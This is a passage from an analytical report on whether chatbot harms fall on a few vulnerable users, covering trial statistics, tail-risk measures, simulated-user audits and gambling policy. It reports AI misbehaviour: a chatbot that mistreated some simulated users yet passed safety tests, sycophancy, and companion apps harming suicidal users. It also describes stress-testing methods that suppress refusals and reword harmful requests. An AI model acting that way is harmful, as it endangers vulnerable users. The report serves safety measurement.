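Age and education don't seem to be much better predictors of who is easily persuaded. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a study of about 900 people in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The effect didn't vary significantly with age, education or trust in AI, but the estimate for trust is imprecise. People one standard deviation more trusting changed their beliefs by 1.9 points more, with a margin of error from 1.2 points less to 5.0 points more.

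These studies are better at ruling out large differences between ordinary people than at finding the rare person who is extremely easy to persuade. Jones and colleagues' students all attended one American university and were about 21 on average. They had no money at stake, and few of them probably cared much about questions such as whether the Earth is smoother than a billiard ball.

### Long, personal conversations

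Persuasion may not work so evenly in long, personal conversations, for several reasons. The most obvious is that people spend very different amounts of time with chatbots. Suppose 100 people are equally persuadable, and each conversation moves them by the same amount. If 95 of them have one conversation a month and the other five have 60 each, those five receive 76% of the total influence, even though they are no easier to persuade than the rest.

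That example assumes that the sixtieth conversation has as much effect as the first, which may be wrong. Jones and colleagues found that people trusted the AI from the start and that their trust didn't clearly grow over five conversations, even when the AI was always right. But those conversations all took place in one sitting, so the finding may not apply to people who confide in an AI companion for a year.

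Repetition may also stop persuasion from wearing off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month, only about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained, but someone who talks to the same chatbot every night doesn't go a month between conversations.

The topic also matters. Most people who discuss immigration with a chatbot have heard the other side before and will hear it again. Someone who asks whether their neighbours are spying on them may not tell anyone else, in which case nobody will contradict a chatbot that agrees. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people stop trusting a bad adviser when they learn that it was wrong, but that is hard to learn when the advice is about a private suspicion.

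A companion may also know far more about a user than the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested. They found that personal information hardly helped the models persuade people, but the conversations were nine-minute arguments about politics. The finding may not apply to an AI that knows who has hurt you and what you're ashamed of. The companion trials lasted for weeks, but they measured loneliness and dependence, not whether the chatbot could talk people into things.

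In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults discuss the same subject with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. They recorded each person's personality, trust in AI and recent trouble paying bills, then asked after every conversation how much the person's opinion had changed. Researchers could use this data to see whether the same people change their minds every week, and whether people in financial trouble are among them.

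However, each conversation lasted only ten turns and covered a fairly impersonal topic: climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation. The data also exclude more than two thirds of the 2,644 people who registered, mostly because they didn't finish. People in crisis were probably among the least likely to complete all four weeks.

### When does influence put the harm in the tail?

Fraud is the clearest example of how influence can cause concentrated losses. To take invented numbers, suppose a scam message reaches a million people and 100 of them lose £10,000 each. The average loss is £1 per recipient, but 0.01% of recipients bear all the losses. A fraudster also has good reason to return to anyone who has already paid, which would concentrate the losses further.

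The victims were not necessarily more gullible than other people. A fake delivery notice works best on someone who happens to be expecting a parcel, and next week that will be someone else. Sabour and colleagues designed their non-existent products to resemble online scams, but their participants spent imaginary money, so an experiment like theirs can show how many people an AI might fool but not how the losses would be divided.

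An AI can persuade many people and seriously harm only a few of them, even without fraud. If it persuades a third of its users to choose a riskier investment, most of them may lose little or even gain. The serious harm will fall on the few who invested money they couldn't afford to lose.

The likely pattern therefore depends on the kind of influence:

| Kind of influence | Likely pattern | How good is the evidence? |
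|---|---|---|
| Changing political opinions | Spread out | Good for large groups, but indirect for individuals |
| Arguing for wrong answers to factual questions | Spread out | Fairly good, mostly from students |
| Steering purchases and investments | Persuasion is spread out, but serious losses may not be | Good for persuasion, but nobody has measured real losses |
| Fraud | Losses in the tail | Follows from how scams work; these experiments don't show who falls for AI scams |
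| Confirming delusions or encouraging suicide | Severe harm in the tail | Case reports and medical records, but no experiments on who is susceptible |
| Persuasion by a long-term companion | Unknown | Almost none |

The evidence on delusions suggests that severe harm is rare and that many of the people harmed had a psychiatric history. It doesn't show how much more easily a chatbot can mislead such people, because nobody has compared how people with and without that history respond to the same conversation. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve that experiment for delusions. A safer version could use a harmless false claim, such as a wrong answer to a physics question, and include people with mental health conditions instead of screening them out.

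## What can an average effect hide, and how can the tail be measured?

An average effect can hide serious harm to a small share of users, and the published trials of chatbots are much too small to detect it. Suppose a chatbot doesn't affect 99% of its users but makes the other 1% lonelier by one standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 84th percentile for loneliness. The average effect is only 0.01 standard deviations, which looks negligible.

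Only an enormous trial could detect an average that small. For two equal groups, the standard formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where *n* is the number of people in each group and *d* is the average effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*). If *d* is 0.01, each group needs about 157,000 people.

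The average effect can also be positive while a small group is seriously harmed. If the other 99% of users each gain 0.02 standard deviations, the average user ends up about 0.01 better off, and a trial with 157,000 people per group would probably find a benefit. That conclusion might be fair if 99 tiny gains outweigh one person's serious loss, but nobody can judge that without knowing that the loss exists.

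The MIT and OpenAI trial had about 327 people using each version of ChatGPT. If one version had harmed a tenth of its users by one standard deviation, a comparison with a harmless version would have had only about a 25% chance of finding a significant difference. Adjusting for people's starting scores would raise that chance to only about 43%, assuming those scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones. Comparing versions also wouldn't reveal any harm they all had in common.

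The month-long experiment with relationship-seeking chatbots was far more precise, finding an average effect of zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations. But the chatbot could still have harmed 5% of its users by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, because the average harm would then be only 0.05 standard deviations.

AI companies could run big enough trials. Two groups of 157,000 people would be about 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Measuring the harm would be harder, since a company can record clicks automatically but has to ask people whether they are lonely.

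### Harms too rare to appear in a trial

Some harms, such as a suicide attempt, either happen or don't. Suppose one happens to 0.15% of users during a trial, which is the share of ChatGPT users in whom OpenAI finds signs of suicidal intent each week. A trial would then have a 47% chance (0.9985^500) of recording no cases in a group of 500 people.

Researchers who see no cases in 500 people also can't conclude that the risk is zero. By the *rule of three*, if there are no cases among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. For 500 people, the limit is 0.6%, four times the rate in the example.

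A few suicide attempts among users wouldn't be enough to show that a chatbot raises the risk either, because some people would have attempted suicide anyway. A trial would need almost 16,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot doubles the risk from 0.15% to 0.30%.

Researchers have faced this problem with antidepressants. According to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, the American drug regulator pooled 24 trials with 4,400 young patients and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on the drugs, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. The average trial had only about 183 patients, so it would have had roughly four cases in the drug group and two in the placebo group. A difference that small could easily be chance, but pooling the trials made it detectable. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* notes that such trials usually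 exclude acutely suicidal people, so even the pooled figures provide little evidence about the patients at greatest risk.

The rule of three also applies to audits of real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company that employs most of the researchers. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six, so the researchers put the failure rate at no more than 0.5% of conversations (3/600).

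That is correct, but Ash could not have failed in the other 594 conversations. A suicidal user would want to know how often Ash fails suicidal users, and six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of almost 40%.

The choice of denominator matters just as much when an audit does find failures. Among all 20,000 conversations, the audit found three about self-harm in which Ash offered no crisis resources. They make up 0.015% of all the conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that an AI judge had flagged, or 3.75% of the 80 dangerous ones that a separate safety filter had missed. The last figure is the most useful for judging how the chatbot itself performs when the filter fails.

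It's not clear that all three were failures, since one of the users wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the chat. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child-safety experts evaluate chatbots, recommends judging whether a reply leaves the user better or worse off. By that standard, a missing phone number is a warning sign but not a harm in itself.

### Why a trial can't show whom a chatbot harmed

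Nobody can live through the same month twice, once with a chatbot and once without. A trial sees each person in one condition only, so it can compare groups but can't show what the chatbot did to any particular member. To see how much this hides, imagine two chatbots, each with 100 users:

| How the month would go | Users of chatbot X | Users of chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely with or without the chatbot | 30 | 0 |
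| Lonely only with the chatbot | 0 | 30 |
| Lonely only without the chatbot | 0 | 30 |
| Not lonely either way | 70 | 40 |

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 30 would be lonely without a chatbot. Chatbot X affects nobody. Chatbot Y prevents loneliness in those 30 but makes 30 others lonely. A perfect trial of either chatbot would find that 30% of people are lonely with it and 30% without it, so the average effect is zero in both cases.

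*What's the Harm?* (2022) shows that even experimental data can't reveal the share of people a change has harmed, but can set limits on it. Here, the trial alone puts the share between 0% and 30%. It can't be higher, because only 30% of people are lonely with the chatbot.

Knowing something about participants beforehand can narrow the range. Suppose half of them have few friends, and 40% of that half are lonely with the chatbot but 20% without it. Among the other half, 20% are lonely with the chatbot and 40% without it. The overall average effect is still zero, but the chatbot must have made at least 20% of the people with few friends lonely, which is 10% of everyone. The same reasoning was used earlier to show that Google DeepMind's AI must have changed the minds of at least 30 people in 100 in the finance experiments.

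### Subgroups, spread and repeated trials

The simplest way to find differences that an average hides is to compare effects between groups, such as people who were lonely when the trial began and people who weren't. This works only if the researchers measured the trait before the trial and the people harmed share it.

Comparing subgroups also takes a lot of people. Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a trial takes four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Groups of highly vulnerable people are much smaller than half, so comparing them with everyone else takes even more participants.

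Researchers who test enough subgroups will probably find an effect in at least one, even if none exists. If a chatbot has no effect on anyone and they run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. They can guard against this by naming a few subgroups in advance, as in the Replika trial, or by testing any unexpected result in a new trial.

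Researchers can also look for uneven effects without guessing who is vulnerable, by comparing the spread of scores in the treated and control groups. As *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* explains, a treatment that affects everyone equally shifts all the scores without changing their spread. If scores are more spread out in the treated group, the treatment may be helping some people much more than others, or harming some. Howes and Chapman (2024) argue in *Understanding variability* that researchers who compare only averages can therefore miss important subgroups.

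But comparing spread is a poor way to detect harm to the 1% of users in the opening example. If the harm doesn't depend on their starting scores, it raises the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by only about 1%. By my arithmetic, a trial would need more than 300,000 people per group to detect that increase, about twice as many as it would need to detect the change in the average.

Comparing variances works much better when the rare harms are very large. If the same 1% became worse off by five standard deviations, detecting the harm would take about 7,000 people per group by comparing averages and roughly 1,200 by comparing variances, which is still a big trial for psychology. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* confirmed in simulations that a single trial has little power to detect differences in spread unless it is very large.

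A treatment can harm some patients without increasing the spread of outcomes. In 11 trials of computer-based treatments for depression, the same study found that the variance was 18% lower among treated patients than in the comparison groups. The treatments may have helped the most depressed people most, which would bring the scores closer together, but a few patients could still have got worse. Lower spread is common in medicine. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* reviewed 208 trials and estimated that treatments reduce the variance by about 11% on average.

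Greater spread can also be misleading. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* lists selective dropout and measurement quirks among its other possible causes, and recommends treating a difference in spread only as a reason to investigate further. The questionnaire itself can create a difference in spread. According to *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, the spread of scores on a depression scale depends partly on their average, so a drug that lowers the average may change the spread too.

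Researchers can also compare the worst-off people in each group. Suppose a trial measures loneliness from 0 to 100, and the chatbot group and the comparison group both average 40. In the comparison group, the five loneliest people out of 100 score 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80, while in the chatbot group they score 80, 85, 90, 92 and 98. The mean for the worst 5%, known as the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), is 75 in the comparison group and 89 in the chatbot group, a difference hidden by the equal averages.

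A *quantile effect* is similar, but compares a single point in each distribution, such as the 95th percentile. Neither measure shows that the chatbot raised anyone's score by 14 points, because the five loneliest people in each group are different people. We can read the gap as an effect on individuals only if we assume that the chatbot leaves people in the same order, so that the loneliest with it would also have been the loneliest without it. A chatbot that comforted lonely people and isolated sociable ones would break that assumption.

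Tail measures are also noisy. In the opening example, the 99th percentile moves by about 0.03 standard deviations, three times as much as the average. But its sampling error is nearly four times as large, so detecting the change would take an even larger trial than detecting the change in the average.

Learning how a treatment affects a particular person requires observing that person repeatedly with and without it. In an *N-of-1 trial*, one person alternates between the two conditions, ideally in random order. For example, someone could use a companion chatbot in three randomly chosen weeks out of six and record their mood every evening. If they felt worse in all three chatbot weeks than in the other three, that would be some evidence that the chatbot harmed them, whereas a single bad week might be due to chance.

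*Individual-centric N-of-1 trials* uses this approach to study how giving up alcohol affects mood. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* explains that researchers can combine many such trials to separate real differences between people from ordinary fluctuations. They can also improve each person's estimate by moving it part of the way towards the average for everybody, and further when that person has supplied little data.

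Measuring people repeatedly isn't enough if their treatment never changes. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* makes this point about studies that measure people repeatedly under one treatment. A chatbot trial that surveys its users every week for a year would have the same weakness, because it would never measure them without the chatbot.

Repeated trials also assume that the effect fades when the person stops using the chatbot, and that little else in their life changes. This is reasonable for a night's mood or sleep, but not for a lost friendship or a delusion, which may last long after the person stops. It would also be wrong to expose someone to a chatbot repeatedly to test whether it makes them suicidal. The best method for measuring individual effects is therefore mostly useful for milder harms.

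### The same advice for different users

Testing a chatbot directly is much cheaper than running a trial, and a developer can do it before anyone gets hurt. But an average can hide just as much in these tests. As we saw, the chatbot that learned to mistreat 2% of simulated users still passed standard safety tests.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's advice looks less safe once you know who is asking. They wrote 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on what people ask on Reddit, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation.

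An AI judge then scored each answer for safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), both with and without the client's profile. The answers were identical, so only the judge's knowledge of the user changed:

| User's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | About 5 | About 4 for health, little change for finance |
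| High | About 5 | About 3 |

The pattern was similar for all three models. A score of 5 means "safe" and a 3 means "somewhat unsafe". If 5% of users were highly vulnerable and got advice that scored 3, while everyone else's scored 5, the average would be 4.9, and a developer who saw only that average would have no reason to worry.

Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts to each question, such as income or debts, and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the score without the profile. Results did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and those users said they'd be most likely to mention, largely because the two lists were so similar.

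I trust the direction of these results more than their size. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the judge's scores against human experts' scores, and they used only three clients per vulnerability level for each theme. The design also partly guarantees the result, because the professionals had to describe how unsafe advice could hurt each client before writing the profile. A judge given the profile of a sick, isolated person with large debts will naturally find more ways for advice to go wrong. But advice can also go wrong in more ways for such a person in real life, so a test that leaves out the user's circumstances will overrate the advice's safety.

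### The worst prompts

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses CVaR to rank 11 models by their worst answers. Each model answered the same 901 socially sensitive prompts, many of them designed to reveal prejudice. Three AI judges scored every answer from 0 to 1 on bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims.

The method then combines the four scores so that an answer with several faults counts for much more than an answer with one. It subtracts each score from 1, multiplies the results, and takes the negative logarithm. An answer that scores 0.5 for bias and 0 for everything else gets 0.69, while an answer that scores 0.5 on all four gets 2.77. The CVaR is the mean combined score for the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 prompts.

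| Model | Mean risk | Mean risk for the worst 5% of prompts | Share of total risk from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

In the results Abhishek and colleagues published for 11 models, ranking by the worst 5% gives almost the same order as ranking by the mean. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, and their scores are so close that this could be chance. For these models and prompts, choosing a model by its average would have led to practically the same choice as using the tail. The paper says that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but the published results don't contain such a pair.

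The last column, which I calculated from the other two, shows how much of each model's risk comes from the worst 5% of prompts. These shares are rough, because the scores are meant for ranking models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest risk by both measures, but its risk is the most concentrated, with more than half coming from those prompts. Llama 3.1 405B has the highest risk and the least concentrated. As developers fix the common problems, the remaining harm may come increasingly from rare cases. Highly concentrated risk can therefore be a sign of a fairly safe product, so a regulator should look at how bad the tail is as well as its share of the total.

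SHARP's scores also depend on the judges, which came from three of the companies whose models it tested. A model that refuses to answer gets a low risk score even if the refusal is useless to the person asking.

### The unluckiest replies

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model that answers a question safely today may answer the same question dangerously tomorrow. Most safety tests ask each question once or a few times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, first taking a single reply to each and then 10,000 more:

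| Model | Requests with a harmful reply in one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On a single try, the two models in the middle looked about as safe as Phi-4, but they were far more likely to fail eventually.

Some of this could come from errors by the AI model that judged the replies. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 replies, even if all of them are harmless. But the judge flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo. Unless Olmo's refusals are unusually easy to recognise, false alarms can't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

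Taking 10,000 replies to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues found a shortcut:

1. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity so that it refuses less often.
2. They collect replies from the unsafe version and count the harmful ones.
3. They weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it.

Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful reply one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those replies. In 500 tries, the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful replies. Each counts as a thousandth of a reply, so the original's estimated rate is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. Testing the original directly 500 times would probably produce no harmful replies. In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to get matching results.

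The method also worked for sycophancy, which is closer to this report's concerns than requests for help with a crime are. However, the researchers tested sycophancy on only 20 leading questions, and every conversation was a single message. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude without the company's help.

Angell and colleagues had another AI model rephrase the requests, and these small differences in wording often changed the chance of a harmful reply by a factor of 100 or more. Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful advice about once in 5,000 tries when asked about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but nearly half the time when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". A company that tests only one wording therefore knows little about the risk to users who phrase the request differently.

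### A tail of prompts or replies isn't a tail of people

SHARP measures the worst prompts, and Angell and colleagues measure the rarest replies, but neither shows whether the same people keep getting hurt. Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot 100 messages, and one reply in 10,000 is dangerous. We'd expect ten dangerous replies. If everyone runs the same risk, those replies go to people at random, and no screening could have identified the recipients in advance.

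Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 people write in a way that gets a dangerous reply one time in 100, and the others never get one. The overall rate is still one in 10,000, but all the danger falls on those ten. It might be possible to identify them beforehand, which is the third of the four claims about concentration. A test of prompts or replies can't distinguish these two situations. The results on wording make the second more plausible, since people tend to phrase things in their own way.

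The users who receive the most bad replies aren't necessarily the ones harmed most, because one person may laugh at advice that another follows. To measure the harm, researchers would have to link each account's conversations over time and then find out what happened to the user. AI companies can already link the conversations, with suitable privacy protections, though Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations didn't.

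### How realistic are simulated vulnerable users?

Exposing suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide would be unethical, so researchers often use an AI model to simulate the user. These simulated users look fairly convincing. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, 27 clinicians rated conversations with simulated patients 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average, and called only 1% of the conversations clearly artificial.

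However, a conversation can be convincing without being typical. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental-health chatbots, notes that there is no agreed standard of realism. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually more direct with chatbots. In a validation study of the same test, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians' ratings of a simulated user's suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, but the clinicians found the style of communication only "somewhat realistic".

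Comparisons with real people reveal larger problems with simulated users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users who wanted help with coding or writing. The measured gap in behavior between the best simulators and real users was about nine times the gap between two sets of real users for coding, and more than 20 times for writing.

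Simulated users are also too cooperative. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators using the same customer-service chatbot. The simulators gave all their information at once and rarely complained about the chatbot's mistakes, which made the task easier for the chatbot. On a 100-point index of human-like behaviour, the best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. The people were also playing a role, so the gap between simulators and real, angry customers might be even larger.

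Those studies weren't about vulnerable users, but simulated patients have a similar problem. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients with human conversations about depression. Most of the simulated patients had moved on from describing their problems by about the third message, while more than 40% of the humans were still describing theirs throughout the first 16. The simulated patients also varied less from one another. The human conversations were partly acted, because real therapy records are private.

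A simulator that produces cooperative, similar patients who soon feel better will leave out the tail, the people most likely to come to harm. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, an increase that a simulator with only cooperative users would miss.

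Other tests err in the opposite direction, by overstating the risk. In the clinically validated audit, the researchers instructed simulated patients to provoke unsafe behaviour and ended each conversation once the chatbot had failed. They describe their results as a minimum level of risk, but I don't think that follows, since most real patients aren't trying to make a chatbot fail. The comparison between simulated patients and simulated healthy adults is more informative than the failure rates, because the researchers tested both groups in much the same way.

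Some tests improve on a single average by reporting results for each kind of user. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gives separate figures for each simulated person, app and stage of a suicidal crisis. Across three Character.AI characters and Replika, the share of conversations with at least five harmful signs ranged from 30% to 100% when the user was thinking about suicide, and from 70% to 100% when the user was planning it. But each combination had only ten conversations, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of 74%. The study concludes that the harm was broadly the same whoever the user was, which seems too strong when some rates were three times as high as others.

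Newer simulators may do better. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) built one from 516 psychotherapy cases by mapping how each patient's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. For example, anxiety might make someone avoid talking about their problems, which isolates them and makes them more anxious. The simulator produced more varied patients than three earlier ones, and 30 mental-health professionals and trainees gave it the highest average rating for authenticity. However, they rated how the simulated patients behaved in an interview with a clinician, not in a private conversation with a chatbot.

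Real people will still do things that nobody thought to simulate. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close they were to doing it. When they later used only the code, the safety filter missed it.

### What studies should report

Most safety tests leave out the information needed to judge the tail. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and few give margins of error.

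Five additions would make chatbot trials much more useful without requiring more participants. The examples below are for an imaginary trial with 1,000 people in each group:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Who was excluded or dropped out | "We turned away 150 people with a history of psychosis. Another 210 left the chatbot group, and 120 left the comparison group." |
| Results by vulnerability and amount of use | "Loneliness rose by 3 points among the 90 lonely people who were already heavy users, with a margin of error of 6 points." |
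| The smallest rate the study could detect | "If we saw no cases of a harm, it could still affect up to 3 in 1,000 users." |
| Counts of severe events | "Two people in the chatbot group and none in the comparison group went to a psychiatric hospital." |
| A tail measure beside the mean | "Average loneliness fell by 1 point, but the average for the loneliest 5% was 6 points higher than in the comparison group." |

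Researchers should measure how much people use the chatbot before the trial, because the chatbot itself may affect how much they use it afterwards. For the same reason, they should measure vulnerability at the start. They should also choose the cut-offs before they see the results.

Researchers who run tests with simulated users should report how they chose the users, whether those users were meant to provoke a failure, and how many times they repeated each conversation. They should also state whether "the worst 5%" refers to prompts, replies or people.

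Counts of severe events are worth publishing even when they are tiny. A single trial with two hospital admissions in one group and none in the other proves nothing. But if 24 chatbot trials all reported these counts in the same way, someone could pool them, as the US Food and Drug Administration did with antidepressant trials, and find a harm that each trial was too small to detect.

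## Should protection target vulnerable users or change the product for everyone?

Chatbot companies should probably start by changing the product for everyone and then add protection for vulnerable users, because nobody can yet identify most of the people who will be badly hurt. Targeted protection suits harm that falls on a few people who can be identified in time, while general measures suit harm that is spread across many users or falls on a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

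Concentrated harm isn't enough to justify targeting. Suppose ten of a chatbot's 1,000 users will be badly hurt. A company screens everyone, flags 100 people including six of the ten, and fully protects those it flags. This prevents six cases and inconveniences 94 people who wouldn't have been badly hurt. A change to the product that halves everyone's risk would prevent five cases and affect all 1,000 users. Targeting looks better if the safeguard is a nuisance, but has little advantage if hardly anyone minds it. If the screening finds only two of the ten, the general change prevents more than twice as many cases.

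### Self-exclusion, affordability checks and loss limits

Gambling regulators have tried both strategies. The most targeted measure is self-exclusion, which depends on gamblers recognising they have a problem. About 84% of the gamblers who lost the most at British Columbia's online casino had never excluded themselves.

Affordability checks don't rely on the gambler to ask for help. According to Forrest and McHale, the British government proposed detailed checks on anyone who loses £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days. The Gambling Commission's version uses credit records. *Financial risk assessments update* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a pilot that tested whether operators could use these records to find high-spending customers in financial difficulty. In July 2026, the Commission decided to introduce the checks in stages. *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026)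 reports that, as of mid-November, the Commission had not set a date for the first stage but planned to confirm the timeline at the end of the year.

The Gambling Commission reports that only about 3% of assessments in the pilot's second stage couldn't be matched to a credit record, whereas the government had expected 20% of customers not to get an automatic check. But Racing Post's *Inconsistent results continue to plague Gambling Commission frictionless checks pilot* reports that credit agencies could reach different findings about the same person. A gambler might then pass or fail depending on which agency the bookmaker uses. The Commission also treats people with very little credit history as showing no financial risk, which could be wrong for a 19-year-old who has never borrowed money.

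Loss and deposit limits fall between the two strategies because they apply to everyone but affect only heavy spenders, and nobody has to work out who has a gambling problem. Forrest and McHale list a limit of €2,000 a month on losses from online slots at Finland's state operator, and a German limit of €1,000 a month on deposits for online sports betting. A fixed limit doesn't account for what each person can afford, so the Netherlands planned to check people who deposit more than €700 a month and bar deposits above 30% of their income.

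Norway makes all customers of its state gambling operator choose a limit before they play. An adviser to the Norwegian regulator told WSHU (2025) that the country's rules assume anyone is vulnerable to addiction, and compared them to airbags. The comparison is good because carmakers don't try to predict which drivers will crash.

Other general measures, such as slower gambling machines, fewer machines and less advertising, change the product or how easily people can get it. In September 2026, a House of Lords committee called for a complete ban on gambling adverts in Britain (Dawson, 2026, *House of Lords committee calls for comprehensive ban on gambling ads*).

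### The total consumption model

The main theoretical argument for general measures is the *total consumption model*, which researchers first developed for alcohol. It predicts that when a population's average consumption rises, more people consume far too much and harm increases. In this model, light, moderate and heavy users tend to change their consumption together, because prices, availability and other people's habits affect them all. If everyone's gambling losses rose by a quarter, someone losing £80 a week would lose £100.

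Kesaite and colleagues describe an earlier review in which 11 of 12 gambling studies supported the model. But heavy gamblers account for so much of the spending that an increase in their number can raise the average by itself. Suppose 100 people lose £1,000 a week between them, and one of them goes from losing £5 to losing £105. The average loss rises from £10 to £11 and there is one more heavy gambler, but the other 99 people haven't changed. In that case, a measure aimed at that one person would make more sense than one aimed at everyone.

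To tell these possibilities apart, Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (2024) also looked at light and moderate gamblers in *The total consumption model applied to gambling*. They divided 39,475 customers of Norway's state gambling operator into 14 groups by age and sex. Average yearly losses ranged from 1,240 kroner among women aged 18 to 25 to 5,929 kroner among men aged 56 to 65.

Groups with higher average gambling losses had higher losses at every level, from light to heavy gamblers. When one group's average was 1% higher than another's, its light gamblers (at the 25th percentile) typically lost about 1.3% more and its heavy gamblers (at the 95th percentile) about 0.7% more. The share of people losing over 13,000 kroner a year, roughly $1,300, ranged from 1.3% to 9.2% across groups.

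This matches the model's prediction, but it's weak evidence for any particular policy. Older men may gamble more than young women for reasons no regulator can change. Rossow and colleagues acknowledge that they compared groups at a single point in time, and that following a population through a change would provide stronger evidence.

Average and heavy consumption don't always rise and fall together. Kesaite and colleagues give the example of Sweden, which rationed alcohol from 1919 to 1955. Total drinking could still rise and fall, but heavy drinking couldn't vary as much because each person had a limit. Strict personal limits on gambling would probably have a similar effect, so a regulator may be able to reduce the heaviest gambling without reducing everyone's.

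### Norway's ban on banknotes

Norway provides one of the few real tests of a measure that applies to everyone. In 2001 it had about 19,000 slot machines in places such as grocery stores and bus stations, according to *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021). On 1 July 2006, the government banned the machines from accepting banknotes, so players had to use coins.

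Hansen and Rossow (2010), in *Limited Cash Flow on Slot Machines*, used school surveys of about 20,000 teenagers in each of the years 2004, 2005 and 2006. Nothing much changed between the first two surveys. After the ban:

- teenagers played slot machines 20% less often
- the share who played them frequently fell by 26%
- all gambling, including other games, became 10% less frequent
- the share with gambling problems fell by 20%

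After the ban, young people who gambled a little, a moderate amount and a lot all cut back. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review of research on safer gambling products, reports that the share who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the share who gambled at least 20 times. The ban therefore seems to have helped the heaviest young gamblers most, without anyone having to identify them.

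However, the surveys had no comparison country, and only one came after the ban. The results would look the same if Norwegian teenagers were already losing interest in slot machines in 2006. The ban also didn't seem to help adults with gambling problems. Rossow (2014), in *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway*, reports that adult problem gambling didn't change after the banknote ban but fell after Norway removed the machines altogether in 2007. It rose again when new machines arrived in 2009, though not to its previous level. Rossow warns that such small percentages can change by chance and that far fewer people were answering the adult surveys.

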